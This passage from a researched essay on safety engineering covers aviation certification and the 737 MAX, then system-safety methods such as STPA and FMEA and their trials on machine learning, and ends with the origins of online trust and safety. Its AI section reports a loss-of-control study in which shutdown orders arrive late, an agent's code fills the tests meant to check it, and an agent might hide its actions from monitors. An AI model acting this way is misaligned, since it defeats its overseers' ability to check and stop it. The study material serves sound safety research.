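Each step up in severity makes the permitted probability 100 times smaller. The scale stops at two deaths, so the same limit applies to a failure that would kill two people and one that would kill 300. Aviation gives large accidents no extra weight, though American reactor experts once proposed doing so for nuclear power. The analysis covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but leaves out sabotage, which is treated as a security matter.

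To calculate the probabilities, engineers use fault trees like those for reactors, and pay particular attention to failures that nobody notices. Suppose a back-up valve fails once in 100,000 hours and gives the crew no warning. Where designers cannot practically eliminate such a hidden failure, the FAA accepts it if its rate multiplied by the time it can stay hidden comes to no more than 1/1,000. Mechanics would then have to check the valve at least every 100 hours. If the main valve fails once in a million hours, the probability per hour of losing both is at most:

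1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The calculation assumes that the two valves fail independently. The fail-safe principle normally prohibits a design in which one failure would destroy the aircraft, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour to a whole fleet. Over 30 years, 1,000 aircraft have about one chance in 10 of suffering a failure that occurs at this rate. If the aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about 10 catastrophes on average over the same period. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It also does not accept a calculation alone when experience indicates that the failure can occur.

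### Three billion hours

A manufacturer cannot show a rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing. If a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). Suppose it does run for n hours without failing. The highest rate that would still have given it a 5% chance of doing so follows from:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n per hour. After 1,000 hours, the bound is three failures per 1,000 hours. Lowering it to one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many hours, and any significant change to the design could restart the count.

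The problem is worst for software, because it fails through design mistakes, not through wear that engineers can measure part by part. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure per billion 10-hour flights. They calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

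Developers also cannot extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability that a program failed on a given input dropped from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. To meet the requirement, a flight-control system that handles 10 inputs a second would need a failure probability of about three in a million billion per input. If the trend held, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach that level, and the last bug alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

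Another idea is to have three teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's version gets wrong is more likely to make another team's version fail. Defence in depth at a reactor has the same weakness when the back-up pumps share a power supply.

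Littlewood and Strigini also argued that, to an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running as long again. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then claims it will run for a million without failure must have more or less believed that before testing.

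### Grading the development work

Regulators respond by checking how developers produce the software. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system and expects more rigorous development where a malfunction would be more severe. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011.

DO-178C has five levels, which match the severity classes. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. The number falls to 69 for hazardous failures, 62 for major ones and 26 for minor ones. Software that cannot affect safety has no objectives to meet. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must be able to trace the code back to the requirements. At the higher levels, people who did not do the work must verify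 more of it.

The tests also become more demanding. At Level C they must run every statement in the program, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear carries weight. These three conditions have eight combinations, but testing four well-chosen ones is enough to show that each condition can change the outcome.

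None of this produces a failure probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard as giving no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back after two decades and recall their summary of DO-178B, the earlier version of the standard: regulators required a very low failure probability, could not get proof of it, and so settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification". Defenders of the standard used the same mathematics to argue that if nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, regulators were right not to demand a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini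 reply that developers should at least say how confident they are, and that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but the results are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the software that checks each answer.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk, which matters under the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

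The best evidence for DO-178C is the record of aircraft whose software was developed under it. Software has contributed to few airliner accidents, and in the best-known cases it did what its requirements specified. This record is some evidence that the software was programmed correctly, but it is little help in judging whether the requirements were right.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

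When an aircraft crashes, the investigation follows Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which ICAO adopted in 1951. The country where the accident happened leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. The only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, though courts and prosecutors may do so in separate proceedings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently of the FAA and can recommend changes but not order them.

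Aviation authorities also try to learn from accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of mistakes and hazards since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from each report and issues alerts about the hazards it finds. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days, though accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA has received about two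 million reports. Since people choose what to report, the total doesn't measure how often anything happens, but a single report can reveal a hazard that no one had thought of.

ICAO brought much of this together in Annex 19, adopted in 2013. The annex defines safety as the state in which the risks of aviation activities are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". This is close to ISO/IEC's "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", except that "controlled" implies continuing work. Airlines and other organisations must run a safety management system, in which they look for hazards, assess the risks, act on them and check whether that worked. In 2024 the FAA extended its own version of this requirement to aircraft manufacturers.

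ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, including 10 fatal ones that killed 296 people. The rate was 2.56 accidents per million departures, up from 1.87 in 2023. If the average flight lasts two hours, there was about one fatal accident per seven million flight hours. Fatal accidents from all causes are now almost as rare as the British authorities in the 1960s hoped to make severe accidents from systems alone, though the comparison is loose because a "severe" accident is not always fatal.

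An agency can collect reports without acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB then found records of more than 15,000 occasions since 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this data but had not moved the helicopter route.

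### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as Boeing had specified.

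Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre, on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The strict ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but kept the classification.

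The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to MCAS without these additional alerts. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

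The FAA was poorly placed to catch the mistake. Under a long-standing system of delegation, it authorised Boeing employees to check much of the design on its behalf. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff did not fully understand how the function had grown. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

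The FAA has practical reasons to delegate, since the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the agency could not easily replace them all. But the employees who check a design on the FAA's behalf still work for a company that wants it approved, and if a failure's severity is classed too low, every later check is weaker.

Congress tightened the rules in 2020, so the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failures and the time pilots take to respond to them. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and change the system or the task if crews cannot reliably do what the analysis assumes. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. The analysis may assume that pilots will respond successfully if an alert is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

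An aircraft can be badly built even if its certified design is sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA capped production of the MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Certification assumes that engineers can write down what a component should do and trace its code to those requirements. Machine learning breaks this assumption because a neural network gets its behaviour from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts using examples. If engineers train a network to find runways in camera images, nobody writes down which pixels make a runway, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the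 European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and the learning process.

DO-178C's coverage tests are also much less useful for neural networks. The code that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single image can exercise nearly every statement in the code without showing how the network will handle the next one. Back-ups are less reliable too, because two networks trained on similar images would probably misread the same foggy runway.

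Testing on more images doesn't close the gap. Even if the runway detector gets three million representative images right, the 3/n rule means its error rate could still be as high as one per million images. With a camera that takes 10 images a second, that would be an error every 28 hours or so on average.

A type certificate covers a fixed design, but some AI systems keep learning after approval. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* therefore distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Developers can test a particular version of a learned system, but a learning system would need continual checks. The FAA wants to start with applications where a failure would do little harm and extend its methods as it gains experience. The roadmap imposes no requirements on manufacturers.

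EASA has gone further towards actual rules. It sorts AI by how people work with it:

- Level 0 automates information gathering and analysis without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

In November 2025 EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning. Supervised systems learn from examples that people have labelled, while unsupervised systems look for patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for later.

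Under EASA's approach, data partly replaces the written requirements used for ordinary software. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represents them, and test how the system handles unfamiliar inputs. They must then monitor it in service for signs that conditions have changed. EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and it asks for more evidence where more depends on the system. Its framework also covers fairness and non-discrimination, harms that aviation safety has traditionally ignored.

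These steps improve the evidence, but they do not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer can loosen the requirement by giving the network a smaller role, for example by having conventional software reject a landing path that would hit the ground. It could also rely on a pilot to notice the error, but that assumption failed on the 737 MAX. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own, and asks that the person have a workable role with suitable training, alerts and a way to take over.

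On 3 June 2026 EASA published a draft of further guidance that extends to Level 3. According to EASA's announcement, the draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. The specifications of November 2025 were still a proposal in September 2026. A second proposal, which would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation, was due in 2026 but was not in the list of recent work that EASA presented that September.

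## Accidents in which no part fails: system safety and its use on machine learning, 1979 to 2026

Aviation's software standards can show that a program meets its requirements, but that is little help if the requirements are wrong, as they were on the 737 MAX. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an earlier example. In December 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in a crosswind. Its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, could open only after switches in the landing gear had sensed its weight. This was meant to prevent them from opening in the air. The switches did not respond to the soft touchdown, so the software kept the reversers shut, as it was designed to do. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and applied high power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment, and five of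 the eight people on board died.

A less serious case happened on Washington state car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive ashore, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks to remove the cars.

System safety is the engineering discipline that deals with accidents in which no part fails. It treats safety as a property of the whole system in use, including the people and organisations that run it. Its ideas go back to American missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s, but the best-known argument about such accidents came from a sociologist.

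### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow studied the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for the presidential commission investigating it, and turned his analysis into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly they are coupled. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that nobody can pause or find a substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can take place next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such a system will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from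 the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Perrow thought that better management could not solve the problem. Operators need freedom to improvise in a complex system but must follow a central plan exactly in a tightly coupled one, and he did not think that one organisation could have both. Extra safety devices also add new interactions. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power but could keep and improve aircraft and chemical plants. Computers have since made complexity and tight coupling more common. Leveson writes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that software allows "unprecedented complexity and coupling".

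In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accept that parts can work correctly and still combine into a disaster, but they argue that such disasters can be foreseen. (AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies test cases.) Engineers had warned that a cold launch could endanger the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. Their managers had come to regard damage as normal after earlier damage caused no accident, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". If somebody usually knows about the hazard beforehand, how an organisation treats bad news matters more than Perrow allowed.

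### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's test

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, young crews land jets about a minute apart on a moving deck. The researchers found that the crews trained constantly, followed strict routines and relied on checking one another's work. But even the most junior sailor could stop a landing, and when the pressure rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most. The crews seemed to combine the discipline and improvisation that Perrow had thought incompatible.

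Such habits are hard to copy. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate made little difference, because the others knew the dissent was part of the procedure. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the archives he found a long series of near misses, although no weapon had exploded by accident and no false alarm had started a war, a record that seemed to support the Berkeley group. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there so that its crew could report whether the radar was still standing if contact was lost. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both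 the radar and the bomber, and commanders might have taken the silence for a Soviet attack, so the back-up had created a new way to start a war by mistake. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, and added that military organisations had often hidden or played down their failures, making them harder to learn from.

The accident record could not settle the dispute. Perrow predicted that an accident would happen eventually, so decades without one do not refute him, and the Berkeley researchers had never claimed that good organisations would have no accidents. There was also no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. In 2009 the engineer Nancy Leveson and three colleagues argued that both sides confused safety with reliability, since an aircraft carrier crew can reliably perform the wrong task.

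### Accidents as a failure of control

Leveson, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had investigated the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. In her view, older methods such as fault trees rely on two assumptions that no longer hold: that the parts of a system behave the same way alone as they do together, and that they affect one another only in simple, known ways. Software and people rarely meet those conditions. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she claims that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

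Her alternative treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, acts on some process and receives feedback from it. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the state of the process. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can late feedback or a mistaken process model.

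Thomas (2024) explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in this way. The spacecraft had engines to slow its descent and software to shut them off at touchdown. The legs shook when they unfolded in the air, and their sensors gave a false touchdown signal. The software's process model then showed the lander on the ground, so the software shut off the engines, as designed, while the lander was still 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such noise, but the software requirements did not mention it.

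### STPA at a benefits office

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 100 are fraudulent. A machine-learning model ranks the claims by how suspicious they look. The office suspends payment on the top 500 while investigators check them over the next six weeks. Sixty turn out to be fraudulent, so each month the office withholds money from 440 honest households. The model still meets its specification. It is 12 times better than chance, since a random sample of 500 would contain about five fraudulent claims.

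The analysis starts with losses, which Leveson and Thomas define as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system. This is broader than harm in the engineering sense because it can include a damaged reputation or a leaked secret. For the benefits office, the losses might include a family being unable to pay for food or rent, and public money being paid to criminals.

They then look for hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. "The office withholds money from an entitled household" is a hazard because, although some families could live on savings for six weeks, in the worst case a family has none. "The model is inaccurate" does not qualify, because it describes one part of the system and a possible cause. They negate the hazard to get a safety constraint, in this case that the office must not withhold money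 from an entitled household. They also add a constraint on what must happen if the office does withhold it, such as detecting the mistake and paying within two days.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The ministry sets savings targets for the office's managers, who decide how many claims to check. The model ranks the claims, the payment system suspends the top 500, and investigators release or refuse the money. Feedback should travel the other way, from claimants to investigators and from investigators to managers and the model's developers. The diagram may already show a gap, such as appeals going to a separate tribunal that never reports to the developers, who then cannot learn which suspensions were wrong.

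The analysts then ask in which situations each control action would be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this, shown here for suspending a payment.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The office keeps paying a claimant who uses a stolen identity |
| Someone takes it when they should not | The office suspends an honest claimant who has no savings |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The office suspends payment before the claimant has received a letter asking for documents |
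| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The suspension continues after an investigator has cleared the claim |

The final step is to work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. An investigator may treat a high rank as proof of fraud because nobody has told her that 88% of the claims she sees are honest. In another scenario, the office records a claim as fraudulent whenever the claimant misses the deadline for sending documents, and the developers retrain the model on those records. The model will learn to pick out people who move often or read poorly. Its measured accuracy will rise because the developers test it against the same records. The office could address this outside the model by continuing to pay until an investigator has found evidence, and by recording missed deadlines separately.

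Beginners often get stuck at this step, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, which also lets reviewers check for missing scenarios.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The American military introduced failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s. Analysts start with the parts of a system or the steps of a process and list how each could fail, then the effects, the causes and any means of detection. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Engineers use this number to help decide what to fix first, but it can rank a nuisance above a fatal failure. A rare, easily detected failure that kills someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a nuisance that is somewhat more common and harder to detect might score 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

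An FMEA of the ranking model would list missing scores, late scores and fraudulent claims with low scores. It could easily omit the 440 honest households, because ranking them highly is within the model's specification. An FMEA of the office's whole procedure might include them, so the scope of the analysis matters as well as the method.

Leveson, who invented STPA, and Thomas, one of its leading teachers, say that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods had found, along with many others, and took much less time and money. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists STPA among "labour-intensive methods" and describes its cost as the main obstacle to wider use.

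### Safety-I and Safety-II

STPA and FMEA both look for what can go wrong. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel calls this approach Safety-I, in which a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong. He proposes adding Safety-II, in which a system is safe if as many things as possible go right. People constantly adjust their work to conditions that written procedures don't cover, and Hollnagel wants analysts to study those adjustments on ordinary days. At the benefits office, an experienced clerk might phone claimants before suspending them, although no rule requires it. A Safety-I analysis could miss these calls because nothing has gone wrong, and a manager who automates her job could then remove that safeguard without noticing. Leveson objects that Safety-I is a caricature, because safety engineers have always studied how systems work as well as how they fail.

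### The case for using system safety on AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, argues for applying this tradition to AI. He says that safety can only be achieved across a whole system, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. His chapter applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI, including that reliable software can be unsafe, that operators' mistakes are often caused by the system around them, that systems tend to drift towards greater risk, and that looking for someone to blame gets in the way of prevention. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe responds to the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, and objects to its mainly technical view of safety. He wants the analysis to include organisational causes and remedies from the start.

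A well-known American case supports him. The developers of a health-care model meant to identify patients who needed extra care used each patient's medical costs as a measure of need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. As Kroll and colleagues point out, the developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it.

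Kroll and colleagues also criticise the habit of adding a human reviewer and then blaming that person for the machine's errors. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman in Arizona who was walking her bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim, and people who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration.

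### Trials on machine learning

The published trials are small, and most show what the methods can find but don't test whether they prevent harm. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine advised project teams, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each for about ten minutes.

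Most participants welcomed the structure, because their own assessments were often improvised. They liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose, and several thought that FMEA covered too little of the social setting. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need a new kind of employee. Participants also had little time for such work, because of launch schedules and rewards for new features. But these were first impressions, and nobody in the study had tried either method on a real product.

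A year later, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods themselves in *Beyond the ML Model*, which studied systems that generate images from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. They then analysed how training data is prepared, how the image model is combined with its filters, and how a film-maker uses the finished tool.

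| Part of the work | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the tool | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, and applying either one to one part of the work took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. This small trial gives no sign that STPA takes less time or finds more problems, but STPA did find some different ones. Both methods revealed that a filter for foreign words might also remove new English words coined by particular social groups, so the tool would serve those groups badly. Only STPA showed that the ethics team might deliver its requirements too late for the product team to use them. Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published research but not against later events, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

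Later work has turned to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA could identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studied an imaginary developer whose staff use an AI agent to write and run code. It based the developer's safeguards on real companies' public documents, then applied three methods.

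An early-stage method related to STPA looks for gaps in a planned control structure. It found about 50 points where the published arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents named someone who could widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it. STPA itself showed how an order to shut the agent down could come too late because the warning sat in a queue or approval was slow. The last method, Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, studies how ordinary variations in work can add up to an accident. It suggested that the agent's code would gradually fill the company's codebase, including the tests that were supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code might also check the explanation instead of the code.

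Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not tell whether any of this happens in practice. They also used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios, and warn that this may have affected which ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to this kind of tool. It found, among other hazards, that the tool might email a report that still contained unresolved errors, or fail to log a request to the model.

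### The need for a boundary and a purpose

The trials found hazards that testing the model alone would not reveal, such as requirements that arrive late and powers that nobody holds. But the methods need a system with a purpose and a boundary. Leveson and Thomas define a system as components working together towards a common goal, and advise analysts to include the parts that the designers can influence. A ranking model at a benefits office fits this description, but a general-purpose language model has no single goal, and its developer has little influence over the offices and hospitals that use it. People interviewed by Rismani and colleagues also doubted whether the methods suit systems with no defined use or many different uses.

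One reply is to analyse each use separately. This fits Kroll and colleagues' view that an "AI system" is the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions around a model. But this approach leaves most of the work to the organisation that deploys the model, which may know little about how the model was trained and may get no warning when the developer changes it. If thousands of organisations use the same model, each may also miss the danger that all their systems go wrong on the same day.

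Carlucci and colleagues instead draw the boundary around the developer, whose staff, rules and computers form a system with a recognisable purpose. This makes the analysis possible but leaves the public outside the system. They treat loss of life as a loss for society, a larger system that they do not analyse. The two boundaries are compatible, and a full analysis would need both, with someone responsible for passing information between them.

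Other limits do not depend on where the boundary is drawn. STPA gives no probabilities, so its results cannot show that a system meets a numerical limit like those for reactors and aircraft. It also offers no way to judge a system's goal. Rismani and colleagues say that STPA might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but could not settle whether anyone should build it. Hollnagel's method assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately hid its actions from the monitors would violate that assumption, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that their use of the method does not cover such agents.

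## Online platforms: safety as enforcing rules on users, 1995 to 2026

Trust-and-safety teams at online platforms assume that some users mean harm. A fraudster on an auction site or a stalker on a social network uses the same features as everyone else, so there may be no faulty part to replace. The teams rely mainly on rules for users, which staff and software enforce.

### Safety among strangers

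Before the web, many online communities governed themselves. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023), in *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*, describe Usenet, a network of discussion groups created in 1979. Its users voted on new groups, and each kept a "killfile" of people and topics to filter out. In March 1993, a user called Mr. Bungle in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, ran code that forced other people's characters into violent and sexual acts. After a long discussion, the members settled on expelling him, and an administrator deleted his account. They later built a system of petitions and mediation. Usenet's users had less success against spam, which helped drive people away. One law firm advertised in 5,500 groups at once.

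On eBay, founded in 1995, strangers sent one another money. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted buyers and sellers to police themselves by watching and rating each other. Meg Whitman, who became chief executive in 1998, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" that the company regulated. In 1999 eBay announced its "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which included customer support and easy access to escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. In 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team that looked for fraud before money changed hands. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues write in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* that "trust" meant users' trust in one another and in eBay, and "safety" meant keeping users safe.

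Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues from company documents that the phrase "Trust and Safety" presented eBay's surveillance of its users as a way of protecting them, which made central control easier to reconcile with talk of "community". Control also suited a company that was becoming a listed multinational. This commercial motive was compatible with protecting users, since buyers soon leave a site where they lose money. Other platforms then adopted eBay's practices.

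In what Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci call the "customer service" model, professionals decide what behaviour is acceptable and members have little say. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) dates the spread of the term "trust and safety" to between 1999 and 2010. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that early teams dealt with fraud, spam and malicious software. After social media became popular in the mid-2000s, these teams also began writing the rules on what people could say.

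### Section 230 and Facebook's rulebook

American law encouraged companies to write such rules but did not require them to. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing had escaped liability in a similar case four years earlier, so moderating could make a company liable for the posts it left up.

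Congress removed this risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its first main provision bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The second protects a platform that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, even lawful material. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. Unlike the operator of an American reactor, someone starting a social network needed no licence and could decide how much abuse to tolerate on it.

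The big platforms moderated anyway. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, attributes this to a belief in free speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility and the need to satisfy users to stay in business.

Facebook's rules were about a page long when Charlotte Willner, one of its first moderators, arrived in the late 2000s. According to The New Yorker's *Why Facebook Can't Fix Itself*, staff often summed them up as an instruction to delete anything that gave them a bad gut feeling. Her husband Dave, who joined a year later as one of 12 full-time moderators, found that the rules were a list of examples with no reasoning behind them. He wrote a framework called the Abuse Standards, which Facebook later renamed the Implementation Standards. By 2018 the published rules filled about 40 pages, and the *New York Times* had obtained more than 1,400 pages of internal guidance.

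The rules grew because thousands of contractors in different countries had to reach the same decision about the same post. Moderators in Manila and Dublin may have different intuitions, so the guidelines broke ideas such as harassment into small parts that both could check. The drawback is that rules applied this consistently can disregard context. Facebook's hate speech rules protected people from attacks based on their sex, so moderators deleted "men are scum" even when a woman had written it about her own bad experiences.

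### When the product works as designed

The people who did this work began to organise as a profession around 2018, when Santa Clara University held a conference on moderation at scale. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) followed in 2020 and an academic journal in 2021. Practitioners formed a nonprofit, the Integrity Institute (Jackson, 2025, *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*), and companies set up the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership.

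The journal defines trust and safety as the study of how people abuse the internet "to cause real human harm", often by using products as their designers intended. Cryst and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a messaging app to threaten a stranger's family. The app delivers the message promptly and accurately, and the harm comes from the message's content. Leveson's system safety also deals with harm from parts that work, but she looks for its causes in requirements and in how the parts interact, while the journal's definition focuses on how users behave.

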